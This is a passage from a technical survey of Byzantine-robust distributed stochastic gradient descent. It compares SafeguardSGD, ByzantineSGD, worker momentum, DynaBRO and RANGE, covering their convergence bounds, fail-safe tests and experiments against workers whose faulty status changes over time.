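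$$\Big(\delta^2+\frac1n\Big)\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is again the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss.

With 100 workers and $\delta=0.1$, the bracket is 0.02, whereas the corresponding factor for momentum is 0.11. The improvement comes from a stronger assumption about the noise. Karimireddy and colleagues limit only its variance, which allows rare, very large values, while SafeguardSGD's proof assumes that no gradient is off by more than a fixed amount. Karimireddy and colleagues object that this excludes even normally distributed noise. Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that their results still hold, up to logarithmic factors, if large errors are as rare as in a normal distribution, though this condition still excludes noise with heavier tails.

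The full algorithm keeps two sums per worker, one over a shorter window and one over a longer window, and a worker has to pass a test on each. The shorter window is enough to show that training reaches a stationary point. The longer one is needed for saddle points, because a model near a gentle saddle takes many rounds to move away from it, and the server has to limit the Byzantine workers' push throughout. With both windows and a little random noise added to each step, Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove convergence to an approximate local minimum, but the number of rounds grows by a factor of $d$, the number of parameters.

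They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, four of them Byzantine, and windows of one and six passes through the data (500 and 3,000 rounds). The loyal workers alone would have reached 91.7% accuracy. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Attack | SafeguardSGD, two windows | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A Little Is Enough" | 91.8 | 21.4 | 22.0 |
| Signs flipped | 92.1 | 22.0 | 59.7 |
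| Gradients 1,000 rounds old | 91.4 | 29.4 | 74.4 |
| Labels flipped | 92.4 | 31.9 | 83.1 |
| Gradient times −0.6 | 89.3 | 21.4 | 23.1 |

The server found all four attackers within 150 rounds when they used "A Little Is Enough". By round 100, the sums of any two loyal workers were between 5.3 and 6.3 apart, while the sums of a loyal and a Byzantine worker were at least 12.5 apart. The server caught none of the attackers that sent old gradients or used flipped labels, but those gradients did no harm. The last attack in the table was tailored to SafeguardSGD and stayed just inside its limits. With a factor of −0.7 instead of −0.6, the server began to catch some of the attackers and the accuracy recovered.

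The comparison makes SafeguardSGD look somewhat better than it is. The geometric median in these tests had to return one of the messages, so each step relied on a single worker's gradient from ten images. Under the sign-flipping attack, even the plain mean of all ten workers reached 81.4%, far more than either median. The result for "A Little Is Enough" is more convincing, because theory predicts that memoryless rules will fail against that attack.

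In step 4, the server uses a worker's gradient before judging the worker, so every Byzantine worker can get one bad gradient into the update. Karimireddy and colleagues exploited this by having four of ten workers send random numbers of the order of $10^8$, either in the first round or after 2,000 rounds of good behaviour, and training never recovered. A single flipped exponent bit could have the same effect by accident. Allen-Zhu and colleagues regard such vectors as trivial to catch and leave a check for them out of their algorithm, but an implementation needs one.

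### The convex forerunner

SafeguardSGD grew out of ByzantineSGD, a method for convex losses that Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li introduced in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018). ByzantineSGD compares each worker's gradient with the others from the same round. It also keeps two running totals for each worker over the whole run. One is the sum of the worker's gradients, as in SafeguardSGD. The other is the sum of $g_{t,i}\cdot(x_t-x_1)$, the dot product of each gradient with the model's displacement from its starting point.

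The second total catches errors that cancel in the first. Suppose a model has one parameter, which hovers around its best value of 0. A Byzantine worker adds −1 to the gradient whenever the parameter is too high and +1 whenever it is too low. The errors add up to roughly zero, yet each one pushes the parameter away from its best value. When each error is multiplied by the model's position, the products are all negative, so they no longer cancel.

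To bring the loss within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum, ByzantineSGD needs a number of rounds of order

$$\frac1\varepsilon+\frac{1}{n\varepsilon^2}+\frac{\delta^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

and Alistarh and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the last two terms by more than logarithms. With 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, those two terms are equal, so the faults about double the training time.

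Keeping one total for the entire run can miss brief misbehaviour. The limit has to allow for all the noise a loyal worker accumulates over the run, and a Byzantine worker can use up that allowance at once. Allen-Zhu and colleagues demonstrated this on a neural network, for which ByzantineSGD was not designed. Four of ten workers behaved correctly except during five consecutive passes through the data, when they multiplied their gradients by −5 without the server detecting them. If the attack began in the first half of training, the network's parameters diverged within one pass. If it began late, accuracy fell to 11% within two passes and never got back above 40%. SafeguardSGD's windows limit how much allowance a worker can accumulate.

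### What the proofs need from a fixed set

In the proof for momentum, the server's target is the average momentum of the loyal workers, $\bar m_t$. Karimireddy and colleagues use the fact that it follows the same rule as each worker's own momentum,

$$\bar m_t=(1-\beta)\,\bar g_t+\beta\,\bar m_{t-1},$$

where $\bar g_t$ is the average of the loyal gradients. This holds only if $\bar m_t$ and $\bar m_{t-1}$ are averages over the same workers. If a worker that was Byzantine in round $t-1$ joins the loyal set in round $t$, it brings along a momentum that was never part of $\bar m_{t-1}$ and may be any vector at all.

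The proof also has to show that loyal messages lie close together, since the robust rule is only as accurate as they are. It follows the difference between two loyal workers' momentum from the first round to the current one and finds an expected square of at most

$$2\sigma^2\,(1-\beta+\beta^{\,t-1}).$$

Each step of that calculation assumes that both workers computed a correct gradient in the corresponding round. A single bad round invalidates the calculation, though the effect fades if the error was finite.

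SafeguardSGD's proof relies twice on the set of Byzantine workers staying fixed. First, a loyal worker's sum stays near the true one because its noise is zero on average in every round of the window, which fails if the worker was Byzantine for part of it. Second, the total harm is small because at most $\delta n$ workers are Byzantine and each has one allowance per window. If different workers took turns misbehaving, each would have an allowance, and $\delta$ in the bound would have to be the share of workers that misbehave at some point in the window. ByzantineSGD's proof has the same structure, with the whole run as its window.

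Permanent removal adds a practical difficulty. The median worker must have more than half of all $n$ workers close to it, counting only those still on the list, so SafeguardSGD cannot continue once half the workers have gone. Take the 100 workers that each fail in 0.1% of rounds. If every failure were large enough to lead to removal, the list would be down to half after about 693 rounds, although nearly all of the removed workers would be working perfectly. (A small error in a single round would stay within the allowance and have no such consequence.)

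Allen-Zhu and colleagues concede that memoryless methods offer a stronger guarantee in theory, because they assume only a limit on the number of Byzantine workers in each round and allow those workers to change between rounds. They doubt that this guarantee is worth much, since the attack in "A Little Is Enough" defeats these methods in practice, and they suggest that robust training may require fixed identities. This is a reasonable reading of their results for the noisy gradients of ordinary neural network training, but it goes too far for workers with accurate gradients, where the error floor may be acceptably low.

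### After the fault is over

Suppose a worker computes one wrong gradient and works correctly from then on. With momentum, the error still has weight $(1-\beta)\beta^k$ after $k$ rounds. This weight halves about every 7 rounds at $\beta=0.9$ and every 69 rounds at $\beta=0.99$.

Errors last longer in the newer averages. The table shows how much of a one-round gradient error is left in the worker's average at $\beta=0.9$, before compression. The values for the two variance-reduced methods apply when the fault affects the gradient at the new parameters but not the one at the old parameters.

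| Method | In the same round | 10 rounds later | 50 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker momentum | 10% | 3.5% | 0.05% |
| Byz-DM21 | 1% | 3.8% | 0.26% |
| Variance-reduced momentum | 100% | 35% | 0.5% |
| Byz-VR-DM21 | 10% | 38% | 2.6% |

With double averaging, the error grows for eight or nine rounds before it starts to fade. Variance reduction gives the new gradient full weight because it relies on the old gradient to cancel most of the noise. A fault in one of the two gradients spoils this cancellation.

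Whether this matters depends on the size of the error. The worst faulty machine that Ma and colleagues tested distorted its gradient by about 5%. With momentum at $\beta=0.9$, that changes the message by 0.5%, which is normally small compared with the noise. If a flipped bit instead turns a gradient of 1 into −1000, the worker's momentum drops to about −99 at $\beta=0.9$ and −9 at $\beta=0.99$. With gradient noise of 0.1, the error takes about 80 rounds in the first case and 720 in the second to become smaller than the noise in the momentum. An infinite value or a NaN never fades, because multiplying it by $\beta$ leaves it unchanged.

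If 100 workers each suffer such a fault in 0.1% of rounds and don't use momentum, nine rounds in ten have no bad messages. With momentum at $\beta=0.9$, about 8 workers send a visibly wrong momentum in a typical round. At $\beta=0.99$, about 51 do, and the robust rule no longer has a majority of good messages. A longer memory lowers the floor against a fixed set of attackers, but it makes rare, large accidents far more damaging.

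Where the fault occurs also matters. If the network garbles a momentum message on its way to the server, the worker's stored average is unharmed and its next message is correct. An attacker who controls the machine can overwrite the stored average, and the error then starts at full size. In Li and colleagues' compressed methods, a garbled message is the worse case. The server adds the garbled change to its copy, while the worker adds the correct change to its own. The two copies then differ by the same amount in every later round, because no step in the algorithm corrects the difference.

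The per-round definition of a loyal worker becomes ambiguous here. BASGD's definition counts a recovered worker as loyal even if it still sends −99 because of an old fault, so a proof that uses this definition can no longer assume that loyal messages lie close together. A proof could instead require that a loyal worker also had no recent faults, but then the Byzantine fraction has to include every worker that failed within the history window.

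Such a worker resembles a cured process in the mobile-fault models, except that a cured process recovers after one round. If $q$ new workers fail in each round and each goes on sending wrong vectors for another $w$ rounds, up to $(w+1)q$ messages are bad at a time, and a majority rule needs

$$n>2(w+1)\,q .$$

For $w=1$ this is the earlier condition $n>4q$. For $w=80$ it is $n>162q$.

### Starting again at regular intervals

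SafeguardSGD can let a worker recover by clearing its records. Allen-Zhu and colleagues tried a version in which the server puts every worker back on the trusted list every 3 passes through the data when it uses one window, and every 6 when it uses two. Their convergence theorem still applies because the proof treats each window separately and requires the Byzantine set to stay the same only within a window.

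They see two benefits in clearing the records. A worker that fails for ten passes and then recovers can contribute again, along with the data stored on it. Loyal and Byzantine workers may also exchange identities every 6 passes, provided they do so when the records are cleared. Their experiment tests neither case directly, but it shows that accuracy stays high under "A Little Is Enough" even though every reset lets the attackers back in. If the server again needs up to 150 rounds to find the attackers, they take part in up to 10% of rounds with resets every 3 passes and up to 5% with resets every 6.

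The method can fail if the set of Byzantine workers changes in the middle of a window. Suppose four of ten workers are Byzantine in the first half of a window and four others in the second half. Every round has a loyal majority, but only two workers are loyal throughout the window, and the server may find no median worker or choose a bad one. Intermittent faults can also cause such changes within a window. If each of 100 workers fails in 0.1% of rounds, about 39 fail at least once in a window of 500 rounds, which the theorem can tolerate, but the number rises to about 78 in 1,500 rounds and about 95 in 3,000.

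Shorter windows would help with this but would miss smaller biases. A bias can be detected only when its total exceeds the accumulated noise. If the noise per round is 1, a bias of 0.1 takes at least 100 rounds to detect, and a bias of 0.01 takes at least 10,000. By then, practically all of those 100 workers have failed.

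## Tolerating a limited number of changes in who is faulty

Karimireddy and colleagues proved convergence without an error floor for a Byzantine set that never changes, and showed that the floor is unavoidable if the set may change with every gradient. Dorfman and colleagues studied the cases in between. In their method, DynaBRO, the server collects several gradients from each worker in a round and keeps nothing after it ends, so the Byzantine set may change completely between rounds. The set may also change during a round, as long as this happens rarely.

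### How a moving attacker defeats momentum

Worker momentum can fail even if only one worker in three is Byzantine at any time. Dorfman and colleagues show this with three workers, each of which sends roughly the average of its last $1/(1-\beta)$ gradients. The attacker wants all three averages to be wrong by about the same vector $v$. It controls workers 1, 2 and 3 in turn, each for a third of the $1/(1-\beta)$ rounds that an average covers, and then returns to worker 1.

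On taking over a worker, the attacker adds one large error to its gradient, just enough to bring the error in the momentum up to $v$. It then adds $v$ to every gradient, which keeps the error there. After the attacker leaves, the worker computes correct gradients and the error decays, but the attacker returns when about half of it is still left. (As printed, the paper's formula omits the large error for workers 2 and 3 after the first cycle, but the proof needs one at every takeover.)

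From the second cycle on, every message is wrong by between $0.48v$ and $v$, always in the same direction, and the attacker can make $v$ as large as it likes. No robust rule can find the true gradient from three such messages, even though two of the three workers are loyal in every round. With $\beta=0.99$, the large error is about $49v$ in the later cycles, but the server cannot screen for it because it receives only the momentum, whose error never exceeds $v$.

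Dorfman and colleagues simulated the attack over 3,000 rounds.

| β | Memory in rounds | The attacker moves about every | Switches in 3,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 3 rounds | 999 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 33 rounds | 90 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 66 rounds | 45 |

The model had two parameters and a convex loss, and the error $v$ ranged from 0.5 to 5 in each parameter. When the attacker stayed on worker 1, the final loss did not visibly depend on $v$. When the attacker moved between workers, the loss levelled off above the minimum for every $\beta$, and it levelled off higher for larger $v$.

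With a longer memory, the attacker needs fewer switches, about $3(1-\beta)T$ over $T$ rounds. In the convergence theorem for momentum, $1-\beta$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, so the number of switches grows only like $\sqrt T$, or about 3,000 in a million rounds. Unrelated accidents would hardly ever follow such a schedule.

### Several gradients at the same point

The server could lower the floor without using old messages by having every worker average $N$ gradients at the current parameters $x_t$ in each round. According to Dorfman and colleagues, removing the floor this way requires $N$ to be of order $T$. Each worker would then compute on the order of $T^2$ gradients over the $T$ rounds, or about 100 million for 10,000 rounds.

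DynaBRO achieves the same accuracy on average with far fewer gradients. It uses multi-level Monte Carlo estimation, which mathematicians first used to simulate random processes. This technique makes an estimate every time using little computation, computes more demanding corrections only occasionally, and scales them up to make up for their rarity.

At the start of each round the server draws a random number $J$, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and $j$ with probability $2^{-j}$ in general. Every worker then computes $2^J$ gradients at $x_t$, each on a fresh sample. Let $\hat g^{\,j}$ be the output of the robust aggregation rule when each worker contributes the average of its first $2^j$ gradients. The server moves the model along

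$$g_t=\hat g^{\,0}+2^J\big(\hat g^{\,J}-\hat g^{\,J-1}\big).$$

If $2^J$ is larger than $T$, the server uses $\hat g^{\,0}$ alone, for which one gradient per worker is enough.

Suppose the server draws $J=3$, which happens in one round out of eight. Each worker computes eight gradients, and the server applies the robust rule three times: to the workers' first gradients, to the averages of their first four, and to the averages of all eight. Say the true gradient is 1, and the Byzantine workers can pull the result down by 0.1 when each worker uses one gradient and by $0.1/\sqrt N$ when each averages $N$. Leaving random noise aside, the three results are 0.900, 0.950 and 0.965, and the estimate is

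$$0.900+8\times(0.9646-0.950)=1.017 .$$

The same calculation gives the following estimates for other values of $J$.

| J | Probability | Gradients per worker | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.959 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 0.983 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 1.017 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16 | 1.066 |
| 8 | 1/256 | 256 | 1.563 |
| 13 | 1/8,192 | 8,192 | 4.649 |

None of these estimates is especially good, but for $T=10{,}000$ their average, weighted by probability, is 0.9989. The bias has fallen from 0.1 to 0.0011. This works because the correction for $J=j$ occurs with probability $2^{-j}$ and the server multiplies it by $2^j$, so the two factors cancel:

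$$\mathbb{E}[g_t]=\mathbb{E}[\hat g^{\,0}]+\sum_{j=1}^{J_{\max}}\mathbb{E}\big[\hat g^{\,j}-\hat g^{\,j-1}\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\hat g^{\,J_{\max}}\big].$$

Here $J_{\max}$ is $\log_2 T$ rounded down, which is 13 in the example. Every intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel and only the most accurate level remains. On average, the estimate is therefore as good as if each worker had computed at least $T/2$ gradients, and its bias is of order $1/\sqrt T$.

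The expected number of gradients is small for a similar reason. Level $j$ requires $2^j$ gradients but occurs with probability $2^{-j}$, so it adds one gradient to the average per round. With 13 levels, a worker computes about 13 gradients per round, or 130,000 over the whole run instead of 100 million.

In exchange, the estimate varies more from round to round, since a rare draw can produce a value like 4.65. Its variance grows with $\log T$, but this variance does less harm than a bias of the same size would.

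For a fixed Byzantine set, Dorfman and colleagues prove that if $\kappa$ is of order $\delta$, the average squared gradient falls at the same rate with DynaBRO as with momentum, apart from a factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$. DynaBRO's history window is much shorter. In a run of 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the window covers all 10,000 rounds for ByzantineSGD, about 316 for SafeguardSGD and 100 for momentum. DynaBRO uses about 13 gradients per worker, all from the current round.

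### Changes between rounds cost nothing

DynaBRO is memoryless in the usual sense, since each update depends only on messages from the current round. The proof never compares the loyal workers of one round with those of another. The guarantee for a fixed Byzantine set therefore still holds if the set changes only between rounds, even if it is different in every round. This includes the case where a network garbles messages on their way to the server, because the garbling does not affect the workers' computations within the round.

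DynaBRO and Karimireddy and colleagues define a round differently, which is why their results seem to contradict each other. Karimireddy and colleagues concluded that convergence is impossible if the set of faulty workers may change in every round, but in their paper each worker computes one gradient per round. A round in DynaBRO lasts for $2^J$ gradients, and the set has to stay the same throughout.

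Their example of two problems with the same messages shows why this matters. In both, each of 100 workers sends one gradient, and the server typically receives 96 zeros and four −5s. In Problem A, loyal workers occasionally send −5, and the true gradient is −0.2. In Problem B, the −5s come from Byzantine workers, and the true gradient is 0.

Suppose each worker averages 1,024 gradients while the set of faulty workers stays the same. In Problem A, almost all the averages lie within 0.1 of −0.2. In Problem B, 96 averages are 0 and four are −5. The median is therefore about −0.2 in Problem A and 0 in Problem B, which is correct in both cases. But if the attacker picks four new workers at random for each of the 1,024 gradients, the averages in Problem B also cluster around −0.2. The server again can't tell the two problems apart, and the lower bound applies.

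The abstract of the DynaBRO paper misleadingly describes the method as tolerating a limited number of identity changes "across rounds". The theorem limits only the number of rounds in which the set of Byzantine workers changes partway through.

### The fail-safe test

Such a change can do a lot of damage. Suppose there are ten workers, and a different one returns a bad gradient at each of eight steps. Then eight of the ten workers' averages are bad, and $\hat g^{\,3}$ can be almost anything. The server multiplies the difference between $\hat g^{\,3}$ and $\hat g^{\,2}$ by 8. At $J=13$ the multiplier would be 8,192, so a single round could ruin the model.

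DynaBRO therefore includes a fail-safe test. Averages over many gradients should be accurate, so the two highest levels should be close together when $J$ is large. The server uses the correction only if

$$\big\|\hat g^{\,J}-\hat g^{\,J-1}\big\|\le(1+\sqrt2)\,C\,V\sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{2^J}},\qquad \gamma=2\kappa+\frac1n,\qquad C=\sqrt{8\log(16n^2T)} .$$

Here $V$ is the largest possible distance between a loyal gradient and the true one. If the difference is too large, the server uses $\hat g^{\,0}$ instead. That value depends only on each worker's first gradient, and at any single step most workers are loyal.

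In a static round, where no worker's label changes, the levels pass with probability at least $1-1/(2nT)$. With ten workers, the chance of a false alarm at any point in an entirely static run is therefore at most 5%.

The test catches only gross errors at low levels and becomes strict at high levels, where the multiplier is dangerous. With ten workers, one of them Byzantine, a trimmed mean and 10,000 rounds, the two levels may differ by about $13V$ at $J=3$, and the limit doesn't fall below $V$ until $J=11$. Dorfman and colleagues prove that the test keeps the expected squared error of a dynamic round at the order of $V^2\gamma$, up to logarithmic factors. A dynamic round is then about as bad as an ordinary round of SGD with a robust rule and no further protection.

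### What the theorem allows

Let $T_{\rm dyn}$ be the number of dynamic rounds. For a loss that need not be convex, Dorfman and colleagues prove that

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x_t)\|^2\le 12CV\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta\gamma\log T}{T}}+\frac{2L\Delta+9C^2V^2\gamma}{T}+16C^2V^2\gamma\log T\cdot\frac{T_{\rm dyn}}{T}.$$

As before, $\Delta$ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change. The first term is the usual error from training with noisy gradients and some Byzantine workers, and it falls like $1/\sqrt T$. The middle term falls like $1/T$ and soon becomes negligible. The last term is proportional to the share of dynamic rounds.

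If no more than about $\sqrt{T/\gamma}$ rounds are dynamic, the last term shrinks at least as fast as the first, up to logarithmic factors, so the changes do not affect the rate of convergence. With $\gamma$ near 1, that allows about 100 dynamic rounds in 10,000 (1%) and 1,000 in a million (0.1%), so the permitted share falls as the run gets longer. With more dynamic rounds, training still converges as long as their share goes to zero, but more slowly. If the share stays constant, there is a floor again, as the lower bound requires. Dorfman and colleagues prove a similar result for convex losses on a bounded domain, where about $\sqrt T$ dynamic rounds also leave the rate unchanged.

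These statements are about rates, and the constants are large. With ten workers (one Byzantine), a trimmed mean and 10,000 rounds, one dynamic round adds about $5V^2$ to the bound. A hundred add about $500V^2$, making the bound useless. The theorem describes what happens as runs get longer, but it gives no useful guarantee for a particular run of ordinary length.

The effect of accidental faults depends largely on whether they happen at a steady rate. If each of 100 workers spoils 0.1% of its gradients at random, about 35% of rounds are dynamic however long training runs, so the last term never goes away. This classification is stricter than it needs to be, because a round counts as dynamic even if only one of its hundreds of gradients is bad and most workers are loyal from start to finish.

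One can instead count every worker that fails during a round as Byzantine for the whole round. The round is then static, and the proof covers it if the server's rule tolerates that many Byzantine workers. With 128 gradients per worker ($J=7$), about 12 of the 100 workers fail at least once, which a median can handle. With 1,024 gradients, about 64 fail, which is too many for a median, but only one round in 512 has $J\ge10$. Capping $J$ at 7 would avoid those rounds and leave about 9% of the bias that a single gradient per worker would give. Labelling workers this way for the whole run would count too many as Byzantine after a few hundred rounds, but here the count restarts each round.

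Silent hardware faults seem to be much rarer than in this example. Even if each of the six interruptions that Meta reported for Llama 3 had spoiled 100 rounds, there would have been 600 dynamic rounds, fewer than the roughly 1,000 that the theorem allows in a run of a million.

### A rule for small Byzantine fractions

The best $\kappa$ any rule can have is of order $\delta$, so the main error term in the theorem shrinks no faster than $\sqrt{\delta/T}$ as the Byzantine fraction $\delta$ falls. But when gradient errors never exceed $V$, a rate of $\delta/\sqrt T$ is possible. ByzantineSGD and SafeguardSGD achieve it by keeping long records of each worker, and Dorfman and colleagues achieve it within a round with a different aggregation rule, the median-filtered mean.

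This rule has a threshold $\theta$. The server looks for a message that has more than half of all messages within $\theta/2$ of it, and then averages every message within $\theta$ of that one. If there is no such message, it returns zero. For averages over $N$ gradients, the threshold is $2CV/\sqrt N$. The squared error is then of the order

$$\frac{V^2}{N}\Big(\delta^2+\frac1n\Big),$$

with high probability and apart from logarithms, compared with $\frac{V^2}{N}\big(\kappa+\frac1n\big)$ for the usual rules. With 100 workers and $\delta=0.01$, for instance, the bracket is 0.0101 instead of at least 0.02.

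The median-filtered mean is not $(\delta,\kappa)$-robust for any $\kappa$. Suppose all loyal workers send the true gradient, and the Byzantine workers send a vector $0.75\,\theta$ away from it. The server includes all the vectors in its mean, so the result is off by $0.75\,\delta\,\theta$ even though the loyal messages have no variance. DynaBRO can tolerate this error because $\theta$ shrinks as the workers average more gradients.

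### A step size that adjusts itself

To choose the step size in the theorem, one has to know $L$, $V$, $\Delta$ and the Byzantine fraction, which is rarely possible. Dorfman and colleagues therefore also analyse a version that uses the median-filtered mean and sets the step size from the gradients seen so far:

$$\eta_t=\frac{\eta_0}{\sqrt{\|g_1\|^2+\dots+\|g_t\|^2}} .$$

This version needs neither $L$ nor $\delta$, though the server still has to know $V$ for the threshold.

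The adaptive version uses a looser fail-safe test, because a tight limit would depend on $\delta$. With $\tilde\gamma = \delta^2+1/n$, a test that uses $\delta$ would allow about $\sqrt{T/\tilde\gamma}$ dynamic rounds without slowing convergence, while the adaptive version allows only $\sqrt{\tilde\gamma T}$. For 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, and a million rounds, that is about 141 dynamic rounds instead of 7,071, ignoring constants and logarithms. Dorfman and colleagues leave open whether adaptive methods can avoid this loss.

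### Tests with switching workers

In their first experiment, Dorfman and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 17 workers. At any time, eight of the workers were Byzantine and flipped the signs of their gradients. The server used the trimmed mean. Every $K$ rounds, the researchers picked a new set of eight Byzantine workers at random, with $K$ set to 5, 10, 20 or 100. They also tested a setting in which the set never changed.

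DynaBRO's accuracy was about the same for every $K$. Momentum did worse the more often the workers switched. It broke down when the gap between switches was roughly as long as its averaging window, and with shorter gaps it did little better than guessing. With $\beta=0.99$, which averages about 100 rounds, training already failed at $K=100$. With $\beta=0.9$, which averages about 10, it still worked well at $K=20$ and slightly outperformed DynaBRO at $K=100$.

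These conditions were hard on momentum because eight of the 17 workers were Byzantine, so one more bad message was enough to end the loyal majority. Each time the experiment drew a new set of Byzantine workers, about four of the old ones became loyal on average, but their momentum still contained flipped gradients. In another test, the Byzantine workers used the "A Little Is Enough" attack and the server took the geometric median. Momentum with $\beta=0.9$ then did reasonably well even at $K=5$, though the general trend was the same.

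DynaBRO performs much better here than the theory guarantees. With eight Byzantine workers out of 17, the trimmed mean's proven $\kappa$ is 432, and no rule can have a $\kappa$ below 8.

The second experiment used 25 workers and CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures. In every round, each worker had a fixed chance of turning Byzantine for a fixed number of rounds, with at most 18 Byzantine at a time. Byzantine workers sent −0.1 times the average loyal gradient, and the server took the coordinate-wise median.

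| Chance of an episode per round | Length in rounds | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | Momentum with β = 0.9, slightly ahead of DynaBRO |
| 1% | 50 | DynaBRO, by a wide margin |
| 5% | 10 | DynaBRO, by a wide margin |

In the setting where momentum did best, only about a tenth of the workers are Byzantine in an average round, so most of the averages stay usable and a memory of ten rounds helps more than it hurts. In the other two settings, the average share is more than a third, and in some rounds Byzantine workers are the majority, a case the theorem does not cover. Dorfman and colleagues got similar results when they allowed at most 12 Byzantine workers, so the majorities do not explain DynaBRO's lead.

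All methods were given the same total number of gradients, so DynaBRO updated the model several times less often than the others. It also used a step size five times as large, except in the test with "A Little Is Enough", where the step sizes were equal. Dorfman and colleagues capped $J$ at 7 throughout.

None of these experiments included the fail-safe test. The workers changed only between rounds, so there were no dynamic rounds for it to detect. The experiments therefore support the claims that changes between rounds are harmless and that long memories are risky, but they don't test the allowance of about $\sqrt T$ dynamic rounds. Nobody yet knows how the fail-safe test's lenient limits would work in practice.

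### Conditions and later work

The theorem with dynamic rounds assumes that no gradient is ever off by more than $V$, as SafeguardSGD's proof does. Dorfman and colleagues say that their analysis could be extended to noise whose large values are about as rare as in a normal distribution. If the set of faulty workers changes only between rounds, a much weaker assumption is enough, namely that the noise has a limited variance $\sigma^2$.

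All workers must also draw from the same data, since averaging more gradients does not reduce the disagreement between workers with different data. Dorfman and colleagues note that applying DynaBRO directly when workers have different data gives suboptimal bounds, and they leave the problem for future work.

An earlier paper, *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data* (2020), covers the case where workers hold different data and the faulty set also changes. In its model, an attacker may corrupt a new set of up to a quarter of the workers in each round, using everything it has learned so far. The attacker must choose the set before seeing that round's gradients, because otherwise the loyal gradients might not be independent. Because the loyal set is not fixed, the target includes every worker's data.

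Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025), in *Trial and Trust*, also allow the Byzantine set to change every round and workers to hold different data, and they need only one loyal worker at a time. As in Kritharakis and colleagues' method, the server must hold trusted examples. It calculates how much a step along each worker's gradient would lower the loss on those examples, and gives more weight to workers whose gradients have recently helped. In each round it ignores any gradient that would raise the loss, whatever the worker's record. A worker that earns trust and then turns Byzantine therefore keeps its weight for a while, but cannot use it for a step that would raise the loss on the trusted examples.

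In Molodtsov and colleagues' theorem, the part of the error that shrinks with $T$ is proportional to $n/|G|$, where $|G|$ is the number of loyal workers. If only one of 100 workers is loyal, that part is 100 times as large as if all were loyal. The rest of the error does not shrink with $T$, and depends on how much the workers' data differ and how well the trusted examples represent that data. This remaining error is small when the workers have identical data and there are many trusted examples, and it does not grow when the set of Byzantine workers changes.

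*EnCAgg* (2026) deals with malicious workers that decide independently in each round whether to send a poisoned gradient or a correct one. It aims to remove the poisoned gradients and keep the correct ones, including those from workers that alternate between the two. The attackers may share poisoned gradients but do not know how the server combines the messages. DynaBRO's guarantee does not depend on keeping the server's method secret.

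## Workers that switch at random between loyal and Byzantine

If workers fail at random, Byzantine workers will sometimes outnumber loyal ones, and no robust aggregation rule can handle such a round on its own. DynaBRO's theorem excludes these rounds. Turan and colleagues' method, RANGE (Robust Aggregating Normalized Gradient Method), tolerates them without the trusted examples that other such methods need on the server. Turan and colleagues assume that any worker may fail but will later recover, so the server can look for correct gradients among those each worker sent earlier.

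### Two states and two probabilities

In each round, a loyal worker turns Byzantine with probability $p_b$, and a Byzantine worker turns loyal again with probability $p_t$. The $t$ stands for "trustworthy", not for the round. Workers switch independently of one another, and any number can be Byzantine at once. An attacker may know everything about the training and choose what the Byzantine workers send, but it cannot control when a worker switches.

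In the long run, as many workers must enter the Byzantine state as leave it. If $\delta$ is the long-run Byzantine share, then $(1-\delta)\,p_b=\delta\,p_t$, and so

$$\delta=\frac{p_b}{p_b+p_t}.$$

In one of Turan and colleagues' examples, there are ten workers, with $p_b=0.1$ and $p_t=0.4$. A worker stays loyal for 10 rounds on average and Byzantine for 2.5, so a fifth of all messages are corrupt. The number of Byzantine workers varies from round to round, and about 3% of rounds have five or more.

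### A filter over time and a filter across workers

The server stores the last $W$ gradients from each worker and combines them in three steps:

1. For each worker, it takes a robust mean of the $W$ stored gradients.
2. It takes a robust mean of the $n$ results.
3. It moves the model a fixed distance $\eta$ in the opposite direction to the outcome.

The server computes both robust means separately for each parameter. It finds the median of the values, discards the share $\alpha$ of values furthest from it, and averages the rest. The share is $\alpha_1$ for the filter over time and $\alpha_2$ for the filter across workers. In the example, $\alpha_1=0.45$ and $\alpha_2=0.3$, so with a window of 40 rounds the server drops 18 of each worker's 40 gradients, and then three of the ten workers' averages.

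If at most a share $\alpha$ of the vectors are bad, the robust mean is within $C_\alpha r$ of the mean of the good ones, where $r$ limits how far any good vector is from that mean in any single parameter, and

$$C_\alpha=2\alpha\left(\frac{1}{1-\alpha}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-2\alpha}}\right)\sqrt d .$$

For small $\alpha$ this is about $4\alpha\sqrt d$. If more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the vectors are bad, at least one bad vector gets into the average and the result can be anything, so the filter over time fails for that worker. The filter across workers fails if the filter over time has failed for more than $\alpha_2 n$ workers.

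### Steps of a fixed length

When both filters fail, the combined gradient may be any vector at all. The third step limits the damage by using only its direction:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta\,\frac{\hat g_t}{\|\hat g_t\|} .$$

However long the corrupt vector is, it moves the model by $\eta$, the same distance as a correct one.

Turan, Uribe and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness of the Normalized Subgradient Method with Randomly Corrupted Subgradients*, studied this step on its own. A single stream of exact gradients reaches the server, and each one is corrupt with probability $p$, independently of the others. On a strongly convex loss, a correct step of length $\eta$ brings the model closer to the minimum by at least about $\eta\mu/L$, because the downhill direction may point partly sideways. A corrupt step can take it the full $\eta$ further away. The model makes progress on average if $(1-p)\,\mu/L>p$,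 that is, if

$$p<\frac{1}{1+L/\mu}.$$

The limit is 50% when the loss is shaped like a round bowl ($L/\mu=1$), 9% when $L/\mu=10$ and 1% when $L/\mu=100$. Below the limit, the model converges to the exact minimum if the step size shrinks like $1/t$.

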